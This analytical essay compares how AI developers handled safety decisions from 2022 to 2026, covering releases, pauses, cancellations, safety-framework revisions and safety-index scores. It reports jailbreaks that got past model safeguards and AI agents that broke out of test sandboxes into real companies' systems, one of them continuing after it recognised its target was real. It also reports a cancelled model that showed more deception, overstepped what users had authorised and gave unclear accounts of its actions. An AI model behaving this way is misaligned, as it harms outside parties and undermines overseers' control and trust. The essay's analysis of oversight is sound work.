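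Anthropic gave Fable 5 substantial safeguards. When its classifiers detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests. The company also began to keep business customers' data for 30 days to help it detect attacks. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a real disadvantage with customers. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards.

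Anthropic still released Fable before the UK's AI Security Institute had finished testing it for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's bug bounty had found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the institute had made progress towards one in what Anthropic called a "brief initial testing window". A high-assurance developer would have given the institute time to finish. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could", which is the aim one would expect a rushed reasonable developer to state.

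Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either new model. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Before the order, Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

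His refusal is only weak evidence of carelessness. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working attack. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 would have protected almost nobody. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the order on 30 June.

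### Publicity, cost and other motives

Anthropic may have had other reasons to restrict Mythos Preview. Bloomberg Businessweek noted in 2025 that sceptics suspected AI companies of talking about danger to make their technology look more powerful. The April announcement did make Anthropic's technology look more powerful. It also came shortly before Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. Bove reports that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. A 1% rise in that valuation would be worth almost $10 billion, quite possibly more than nine weeks of sales of one model.

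So publicity could have made up for what Anthropic lost by restricting the model. But Anthropic did not invent the danger, since the maintainers of the affected software patched the flaws that it described in detail. It could also have got plenty of attention by selling the best hacking model in the world, and the leak shows that it was cautious before it announced anything. The April announcement is weak evidence of Anthropic's care, because a company seeking publicity would also have made it. The money and staff that Anthropic put into the safeguards are better evidence.

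The model may also have been too expensive to serve widely. Mythos Preview's list price was 2.5 times Fable 5's, and Anthropic intended to remove even Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks unless it had enough computing capacity. A shortage of chips would have made the restriction much less of a sacrifice, but it would not explain why Anthropic limited partners to cybersecurity or offered them so much free use. At list price, $100 million buys 800 billion output tokens. The release date doesn't show whether safety or cost was the reason for the restriction, because the stronger safeguards and the cheaper model arrived on the same day.

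The objection that partners paid is weaker, because they paid only after using up their free credits, and Anthropic could have charged far more customers by selling the model to everyone. Glasswing may still have been a good way to win large clients, several of which run the cloud services that sell Anthropic's models.

A more serious objection is that Anthropic's own staff had already been using the model for six weeks when it was announced. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes the company as saying that it often gave the model more freedom and less human supervision than earlier ones. Employees estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, though Anthropic calculated that its overall research progress had less than doubled in speed.

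Keeping the model from customers reduced the risk that criminals would misuse it, but did little about the risk that the model would misbehave inside Anthropic. Because of that second risk, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, its first review of this kind. The review was short, and Anthropic later found problems in its safety processes that the review had not prevented. Anthropic judged the risk from misalignment to be very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

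Internal use also affects how much of its lead Anthropic gave up during the nine weeks. Kokotajlo's audience expected a leading company to spend about one month of its lead on safety, and Anthropic appears to have spent two. But a company that withholds a model from customers while its own researchers use it keeps its technical lead and may even extend it. The Next Web reports that Fable 5 topped every major benchmark when it came out. Anthropic gave up sales, which matters, but there is little sign that it fell behind.

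### Whether other developers followed

Amodei has compared the 2022 decision to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by going first even though all would be better off if everyone waited. One company's restraint does more good if it persuades others to wait too. Every rival knew about the Mythos restriction, so it had a better chance of doing this than the quiet decision in 2022.

OpenAI had also withheld a language model, GPT-2, at first in 2019. Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI acted on a general worry about what the model might do, and that GPT-2 proved harmless. Anthropic, by contrast, had specific evidence of danger.

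There is little evidence that OpenAI followed Anthropic's example. It released GPT-5.5 to the public later in April. GPT-5.5 may not have been as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, so GPT-6 Astra is a fairer comparison. OpenAI released Astra in September, with safeguards, despite rating its hacking ability "Critical". By then Anthropic had been selling Fable 5 on similar terms for most of the summer, so OpenAI was no less restrained than Anthropic was at that point.

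Google's position is harder to judge. It used Mythos Preview as a Glasswing partner, and after the June suspension it joined Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft in drafting a common way to score how serious a jailbreak is. This cooperation is useful, but it required Google only to help manage the risks of another company's model. Google did not have to hold back one of its own to take part.

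## Models cancelled or delayed after the 2026 test incidents

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability. The models were supposed to stay inside simulated networks. By the end of November, OpenAI had halted some of its training and cancelled a flagship model, and Anthropic had delayed training its next one. Anthropic's earlier acts of restraint all concerned models that already existed, so this delay is better evidence of whether the company will hold back from building one.

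### Who found the break-ins

OpenAI's models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI did. On 16 July it reported an intrusion and blamed an autonomous AI system, without naming OpenAI (Metz, *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and announced the incident on 21 July (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*).

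OpenAI went public quickly, two days after it detected the problem, but it had limited choice because Hugging Face was already investigating and might well have traced the intruder. OpenAI described the event as an "unprecedented cyber incident" and published a full technical report on 26 August.

A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, two weeks before they reached Hugging Face, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). Pausing one evaluation to investigate would have taken little effort. OpenAI had made a similar mistake in 2025, when it launched a flattering version of ChatGPT even though some of its testers thought the behavior was off. If the staff were getting many such alerts in June and most were false alarms, a fairly careful team might also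 have let the evaluation continue.

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations and began searching the records of 141,006 test runs for similar incidents. By 24 July it had found three, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. It published its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by then had not noticed the incidents.

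Anthropic could probably have settled the matter with those organisations privately, so its decision to publish is good evidence of candor. But if the search took only a day in July, a routine check of the records could have caught the first incident in April. Anthropic accepts that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that watching the tests as they ran would have helped.

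The partner was Irregular, an Israeli company that builds and runs hacking tests for AI developers. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, tests that should have been sealed off were connected to the internet. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic widened its search in September to about 481 million transcripts and raised its count to four incidents, all in tests built by Irregular. Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, and allowed its own employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

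Other developers had used Irregular too. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed a second incident from one of Irregular's tests, according to Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. The next day, Meta confirmed that it had also had an incident in an Irregular test, a few hours after the news site The Information reported it. Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, had broken into one outside service, and Meta learned of this only because Irregular told it (Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). Meta's first statement didn't say when the break-in happened but promised a full account later.

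Google was the last developer to confirm an incident, saying on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Irregular said it had notified all the affected developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

| Developer | Date of the break-in | Who found it first | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
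| OpenAI | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI named its models on 21 July |
| Anthropic | April onwards | Anthropic, on 23–24 July | Anthropic announced it on 30 July |
| Meta | — | Irregular | The Information reported it on 5 August; Meta confirmed it that day |
| Google | May | Irregular, in July | Google confirmed it on 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry |

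One disclosure seems to have led to the next. Anthropic started its review because of OpenAI's announcement, and Google says Irregular re-examined its own work after the news about Hugging Face (RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów*). If OpenAI had kept quiet, the companies might have learned about the spring incidents much later or not at all. A developer that discloses a failure can make its rivals' testing safer as well as its own.

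### Google's seven weeks

Google disclosed the break-ins about seven weeks after Irregular's warning, and only when the Wall Street Journal contacted it. Google said it had not thought a public statement necessary because Gemini did no harm and stopped each time it identified the target as real (Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*). It compared the incidents to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for flaws and report them to the company. Google had notified all three companies and the federal authorities.

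The comparison is weak, since a company that offers a bug bounty has invited people to look for flaws. The rest of the defense has some merit. Google told the people who most needed to know, and a model that stops by itself is less alarming than one that carries on. But Anthropic reported the same behavior from its newest model and published anyway. It also published the worse case of an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was real and kept going. Google has not said which Gemini model was involved, only that it was not the newest.

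Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety group Nightingale Collective, criticised Google for the delay and for ruling out a more serious problem too quickly. Google had called the incidents a mix-up rather than misalignment. That may be right, but outsiders need the facts to judge it. Google had handled outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro similarly in 2025, when it named the testers only once TIME was about to publish.

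None of this shows that Google's tests were less secure than its rivals'. All four companies used the same contractor, and three of them first learned of at least one incident because someone else discovered or disclosed it. The timing of the announcements is better evidence of how the companies handle bad news than of how well they prevent incidents.

### OpenAI pauses training

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI slowed some of its most advanced work. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on models it meant to release (Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*). This later stage of training rewards a model for completing tasks well. OpenAI used the time to improve security, isolation and monitoring, and said it was willing to slow down again if it could not guarantee enough control.

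GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, about six weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident. The two-week pause probably delayed the launch by at most two weeks, and perhaps less, since OpenAI could do other work on the model in the meantime. OpenAI also had a strong practical reason to pause. It had just learned that its own models could exploit flaws in its research infrastructure, so continuing to train similar models on it would have been reckless even for a company that cared only about its own property.

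OpenAI paused again in the autumn. It stopped training some of its most capable models and restricted their use of tools after an agent got round limits on its internet access, according to a headline carried by NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had resumed by 17 November, but only after cutting the models off from the internet. It describes the pause as brief and the restart as recent.

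The second pause is somewhat better evidence of care than the first. OpenAI had warned in the summer that it might slow down again, and it did so when a similar problem came up. Before restarting training, it also cut off the model's internet access, which made the model harder to train for work that depends on the internet. The recurrence is less reassuring, since the first pause was meant to deal with the problem.

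OpenAI's monitoring of its training runs was incomplete before the incidents. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company wrote that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade to its flagship that it had planned to release in October through ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the new model was less "lazy", meaning it gave up less often when a task became hard. But it did not meet OpenAI's standard for staying within what users had authorised, or for telling them clearly what it had done. NDTV Profit reports that in internal tests the model also showed more deceptive behavior than GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this could create safety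 risks.

The improvement and the failures may be connected. A model that keeps trying when the permitted route is blocked has more opportunities to take one that isn't permitted, and may then have more to conceal. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation. If it is right, developers will often face the same choice, because customers want persistent models.

After the flattery episode in 2025, OpenAI promised that problems with deception and reliability could block a launch. When GPT-6.1 Astra had bad test results before its launch, OpenAI cancelled it, which is good evidence that its process had improved. The cancellation is also unusual among the cases since 2022 because OpenAI was worried about what the model might do by itself. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it was mainly worried about what criminals would do with the model.

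It is harder to judge how much OpenAI gave up. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and stayed on sale. OpenAI also released GPT-6.1 Sol, an upgrade to its cheaper model, at its DevDay event at about the time of the cancellation (Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*). GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, so customers who expected a better flagship in October waited two and a half to seven weeks longer.

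OpenAI remained competitive after the delay. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company reports that its new flagship scored 5.5 points higher on a test of professional work than Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released eight days earlier, and did so at 5% of the cost. OpenAI also cut the price of Astra by 20%.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cancel the model. A business that lets an AI agent work on its files will be angry if the agent exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. After a summer of break-ins, a similar failure by a product on sale would have been especially embarrassing for OpenAI, which was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A developer that cared mostly about its customers might therefore have cancelled the model too. The decision is still hard to reconcile with a rushed unreasonable developer, which would probably have released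 the model with a warning and patched it later. The decision distinguishes a rushed reasonable developer from a high-assurance one much less clearly, because both would refuse to ship a model that was worse than its predecessor in this way.

After the cancellation, OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models that it rates "Critical" for hacking and "High" for biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra is also its first public model rated "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters. So although it was unwilling to release a model that behaved worse than the last one, it would still release one that was more dangerous if misused or used to develop AI, provided it thought the safeguards were good enough.

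### Amodei's two essays

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He said he had changed his position because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had carried out attacks that went beyond their task. He warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

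Amodei proposed three steps, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like its employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law might be an obstacle. Third, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Amodei thought that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. Sam Altman replied that he agreed and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks.

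Anthropic committed to taking in evaluators and OpenAI followed, but neither has given them the full access of an employee, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He attributes this to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property, and still considers the arrangement worthwhile. The limit is predictable, because an evaluator with full access could see whatever makes the company's research fast.

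Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, turned to legislation. It proposed rules for frontier developers only, with five elements that Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
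- Every frontier developer would have to take in embedded evaluators.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work.
- Regulators would block models that passed certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei did not propose specific levels.

He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that refused to comply could endanger everyone. He was arguing for a law, so he had a reason to play down what companies will do without one. Still, he runs one of the industry's most safety-minded companies, and this is a fairly low estimate of how careful the industry is by default.

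Critics attacked the plan from both sides. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who would control AI, and that costly rules would protect the biggest developers from competition. Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, not just slow its development (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz found no explanation of how Anthropic would realise this in time.

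### What Anthropic did by itself

Amodei also announced three measures that Anthropic had taken without waiting for a law or for its rivals. It had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, at least six weeks. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse. Whenever a new model advanced the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using that model for capabilities research, meaning work to make future models more powerful.

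The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused it and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and planned to move more than 100 others, including leaders of its capabilities work. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Many of these were presumably minor, but the company's security still seems to have needed a lot of work.

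Outsiders cannot check most of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from a software developer's newsletter called *Tech Trenches*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides when its safety work is good enough. Large training runs can also be delayed for ordinary reasons, and a company would rather attribute a delay to caution.

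The best evidence that Anthropic did delay the run is in its prospectus. On 26 October, more than a month before the essay, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to guard against theft. It listed the delay among the risks to the business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. As *Tech Trenches* concedes, a false statement in the prospectus would have exposed Anthropic to legal trouble. A company trying to impress the public would hardly have first disclosed the delay in a list of risk factors, so publicity is a less likely motive for the delay itself, though it may still explain the way Amodei later announced it.

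Anthropic's policy did not clearly require any of the three measures, and the company did not invoke either of the two conditions under which it has promised to delay. This is the second time, after Mythos Preview, that Anthropic's leaders have been more cautious than its rules required. But Amodei presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so he can end them without breaking a promise.

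### How much six weeks is worth

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". He argued that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If "a few months" means three, or about 13 weeks, Anthropic was risking nearly half of a typical lead over its American rivals. It was risking between 12% and 23% of its lead over Chinese companies. Six weeks is also more than the one month that Kokotajlo's audience expected a leading company to spend on safety.

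*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, gives a very different figure. It estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or one day for every 14 to 21 days of delay.

This could happen in several ways. Pretraining is only one source of progress, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. The company can use those weeks to improve its methods, so that the later run produces a better model. A rival may also reach the dangerous capabilities first, in which case Anthropic's schedule hardly affects when they first appear.

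The two estimates don't contradict each other, because Amodei was describing what Anthropic might lose and the forecasters were estimating what the world would gain. Anthropic's possible loss is the better measure of its willingness to make sacrifices. For anyone estimating the risk of a catastrophe, the two or three days matter more, and by that measure one company's restraint achieved almost nothing directly. Even the full six weeks are only 12% of the shorter delay that Amodei had hoped for in September, and 6% of the longer one. (The safety work that Anthropic does during the delay may be worth more than the postponement itself.)

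The loss may also have been smaller than he suggested. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it had new products to sell throughout the winter. Investors evidently did not treat the six-week delay as a disaster, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the essay. The rise does not prove that they liked the delay, because it had been in the prospectus for a month, and the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

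If markets reward a company for slowing down, later delays will be weaker evidence of caution, because a careless company would also have a reason to delay. That objection applies less to this delay, because when Anthropic decided on it, before 26 October, its shares were not yet trading and it could not have known how investors would react.

Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, one of its product leaders had spoken of "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build its successors. All four releases came before Amodei's essay, so they were not a response to it, but they show that Anthropic held back while at least one strong competitor was moving fast. Anthropic was prepared to stop alone for six weeks, nine months after arguing that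 doing so would help nobody. However, its old pause commitment would have had it wait for as long as its safeguards were inadequate.

The pause in releases could be the more expensive measure, since it stops Anthropic from selling models it has already paid to train. So far it is also the opposite of what some of Anthropic's employees feared in November. But the pause will end once Anthropic is better at detecting misuse by customers. One of the employees' worries was models that mislead their monitors, and better filters would do nothing about those.

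The 14-day wait addresses a weakness in how Anthropic handled Mythos Preview, which got only a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use. Two weeks gives safety researchers much more time with a new model before it starts to help design the next one. But Anthropic decides for itself what counts as capabilities research, which is hard to separate from safety research because a tool that speeds up safety experiments will usually speed up other experiments too.

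Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times the 14 days that Anthropic will try alone. The difference roughly measures how much competition limits Anthropic's caution, since he evidently thinks the longer wait would be sensible if everyone had to observe it. The 14-day wait comes just after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

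### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the two wrote they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

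The plan resembles the pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would apply to competitors at the same time, which removes the main argument against such a commitment. It also means OpenAI gives up nothing until the others agree, so the proposal is much weaker evidence of caution than the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Any such agreement needs a measure of ability that rivals can compare. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the words (more exactly, the tokens) that actually came next, then

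perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words each time. If the probability is one in five, the perplexity is 5, which is a better score. Anyone with the same text and access to the model's probabilities can calculate its perplexity.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that limiting perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. This drawback is serious because reinforcement learning was the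 part of training that OpenAI stopped for two weeks that summer when its models got out.

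## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the main cases. The third column lists what the developer gave up by being careful, or would have given up if it had been. The sixth shows whether anyone outside the company already knew of the problem when the company acted.

| Case | What the developer did | Cost of care | Hazard | Rival close? | Outsiders knew? | Rule in force |
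|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | Anthropic kept it private | Probably the lead in consumer AI | Speculative | None had launched | No | None |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | OpenAI tested it for six months | A few months of sales | Low | Not at first | No | None |
| Bing in India, 2022 | Microsoft skipped a joint review | Very little | Low | No | No | Company procedure |
| Superalignment, 2023–24 | OpenAI gave the team far less than it promised | Up to 20% of its 2023 computing power | Grave but distant | Yes | No | Own promise |
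| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI fitted its final tests into a week | Perhaps a few weeks | Low | Yes | No | Own framework |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Anthropic delayed it for more tests | 10 days | Suspected help with bioweapons | Yes | No | Own policy |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Google reported 22 days late | Very little | Moderate | Yes | Yes | Seoul pledge |
| o3, April 2025 | OpenAI gave outsiders little time | A few weeks | Near the limit in biology | Yes | Yes | Own framework |
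| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI overruled testers' doubts, then reversed the update | Some user growth | Harm to vulnerable users | Yes | Only after launch | Own guidelines |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic added stricter safeguards | Building and running filters | Possible help with bioweapons | Yes | No | Own policy |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | xAI released it with no report and weak safeguards | Little | Serious in biology | Yes | Yes | Seoul pledge |
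| Grok images, 2025–26 | xAI acted only under pressure | Some use of the product | Severe, but not catastrophic | — | Yes | Law |
| Pause commitment, February 2026 | Anthropic withdrew it | Possibly a long pause | Grave and approaching | Yes | — | Own policy |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic restricted it for nine weeks | Nine weeks of general sales | Serious in hacking | Not in hacking | Partly, after a leak | None |
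| GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, April and June 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic launched before the UK institute had finished testing | Probably days or weeks | Serious in hacking | Yes | The institute did | None |
| Training pause, summer 2026 | OpenAI stopped part of its training | Two weeks at most | Real break-ins | Yes | Yes | None |
| Test break-ins, summer 2026 | Meta and Google confirmed theirs only once the press had the story | Embarrassment | Limited harm | Yes | The contractor did | None to tell the public |
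| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI cancelled it | 2½ to 7 weeks | Deception and overreach in tests | Yes | No | Own standards |
| Anthropic's next model, late 2026 | Anthropic delayed training | At least six weeks | Theft and misalignment | Yes | No | None |

Eight of the 19 rows describe restraint, all by Anthropic or OpenAI. The two longest periods of restraint came first, when no rival had launched a comparable product and both companies could wait for months. No delay in the table since then has lasted longer than nine weeks, although Anthropic's current one may still get longer. This pattern is what one would expect if competition shortened the later delays, but two early cases are too few to prove that it did.

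### Launch dates and testing plans

The claim that launch dates take priority over testing plans fits GPT-4o best, because OpenAI's leaders chose the date first. It also fits GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. It doesn't fit Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic postponed, or GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled.

In both exceptions, the company's own staff had evidence of a specific danger. With the flattering update, they had only an impression that something was off. No developer in the table postponed a launch so that a government institute could finish its work, even when that institute had already found a jailbreak. So the pattern applies to how long developers test, but not to how they respond to what they find. Such a developer will probably stop for a danger it finds in the time allowed for its own tests, and will rarely extend that time to look for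 dangers it might have missed.

### Promises that became expensive

The second candidate pattern is that developers loosen promises when keeping them becomes costly and breaking them carries no penalty. Superalignment and Anthropic's pause commitment are clear examples, and there is now a broader count. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks, one commitment at a time. About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. These are the totals for the five largest developers:

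| Developer | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Newly added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| OpenAI | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| xAI | 43 | 23 | 22 |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 |

Meta is an exception, and so is Google's most recent revision, which strengthened ten commitments and weakened six. Counting new commitments as improvements lowers the share of weakenings to just under half of all the changes Zhu found across the seven developers. A simple count also gives a promise to pause the same weight as a promise to publish a list, so it can't show whether a framework became weaker overall.

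Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest shares of weakening in this table, but that doesn't make them the least careful. They had made more detailed promises than most companies, so they had more to weaken. The count also covers only two of Anthropic's seven revisions, including the largest. Language models did much of the coding, and only Zhu checked it independently of them. When two other models coded a sample of 50 commitments, they found slightly less weakening, but weakening still dominated.

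The burden of keeping a promise explains only some of the loosening. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access, but its 2025 revision left only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation. Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, though keeping the list can't have been much of a burden. Some burdensome promises also survived. Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI kept its 2025 promise to let deceptive behavior block a launch.

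Penalties may help less than one would hope. California can now fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer can avoid the fine by weakening the framework first. Zhu found a weakening share of 78% in revisions completed before the law took effect in January 2026 and 72% in later ones. With so few revisions, that difference is too small to mean much. Companies were also more open about strengthening their frameworks than about weakening them. By Zhu's stricter standard, their published explanations did not identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions.

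### What prompts restraint

Five of the eight acts of restraint came after tests or real break-ins had given the developer a specific reason to worry about its models. These five involved Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Mythos Preview, GPT-6.1 Astra and the models that OpenAI stopped training in the summer. The first Claude is the clearest exception, because Anthropic was worried about a race that had not started. Anthropic's delay in late 2026 is a partial exception. Amodei denied that any particular incident had caused it, but he had already cited OpenAI's break-ins as a reason to slow down.

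Publicity mattered less than the third candidate pattern suggests. Outsiders clearly knew of the problem beforehand in only one of the eight cases, OpenAI's training pause. Public anger did lead to repairs, such as the reversal of the flattering update, OpenAI's new exit terms and xAI's restrictions on sexual images. But companies make such repairs after the harm has begun, and they usually give up less by doing so than by holding back a product.

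Most of the developers in the table that held back did so after seeing specific evidence of a hazard, but several others had such evidence and carried on. xAI took months to act on the illegal images, and OpenAI launched o3 after little outside testing despite the model's results in biology.

### How much developers differ

Testing the fourth candidate pattern requires a method that grades every developer the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collects evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from dangerous-capability evaluations to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, grade each company in the areas they know best and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the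 six area scores, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

*AI Safety Index 2024* came out in December 2024, and the institute published two more editions in July and December 2025. Six companies have appeared in every edition.

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
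| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | — | — | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | — | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | — | — | — | 0.33 |

These scores support the pattern for companies that are far apart. In July 2026, Anthropic was 2.01 points ahead of xAI, while none of the six long-standing companies' scores has varied by more than OpenAI's 0.99 over time. The pattern does not hold for companies with similar scores. OpenAI has risen by 0.96 since the first edition, overtaking Google, and that rise is larger than the current gap between Anthropic and Google.

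xAI has mostly been less careful than the others, though its report on Grok 4.20 was thorough. OpenAI and Anthropic have been careful in some cases and less careful in others. OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's tests in 2024 but cancelled a flagship in 2026, and Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment nine months before it delayed a training run. For those two companies, knowing the circumstances of a decision may help a forecaster as much as knowing who made it.

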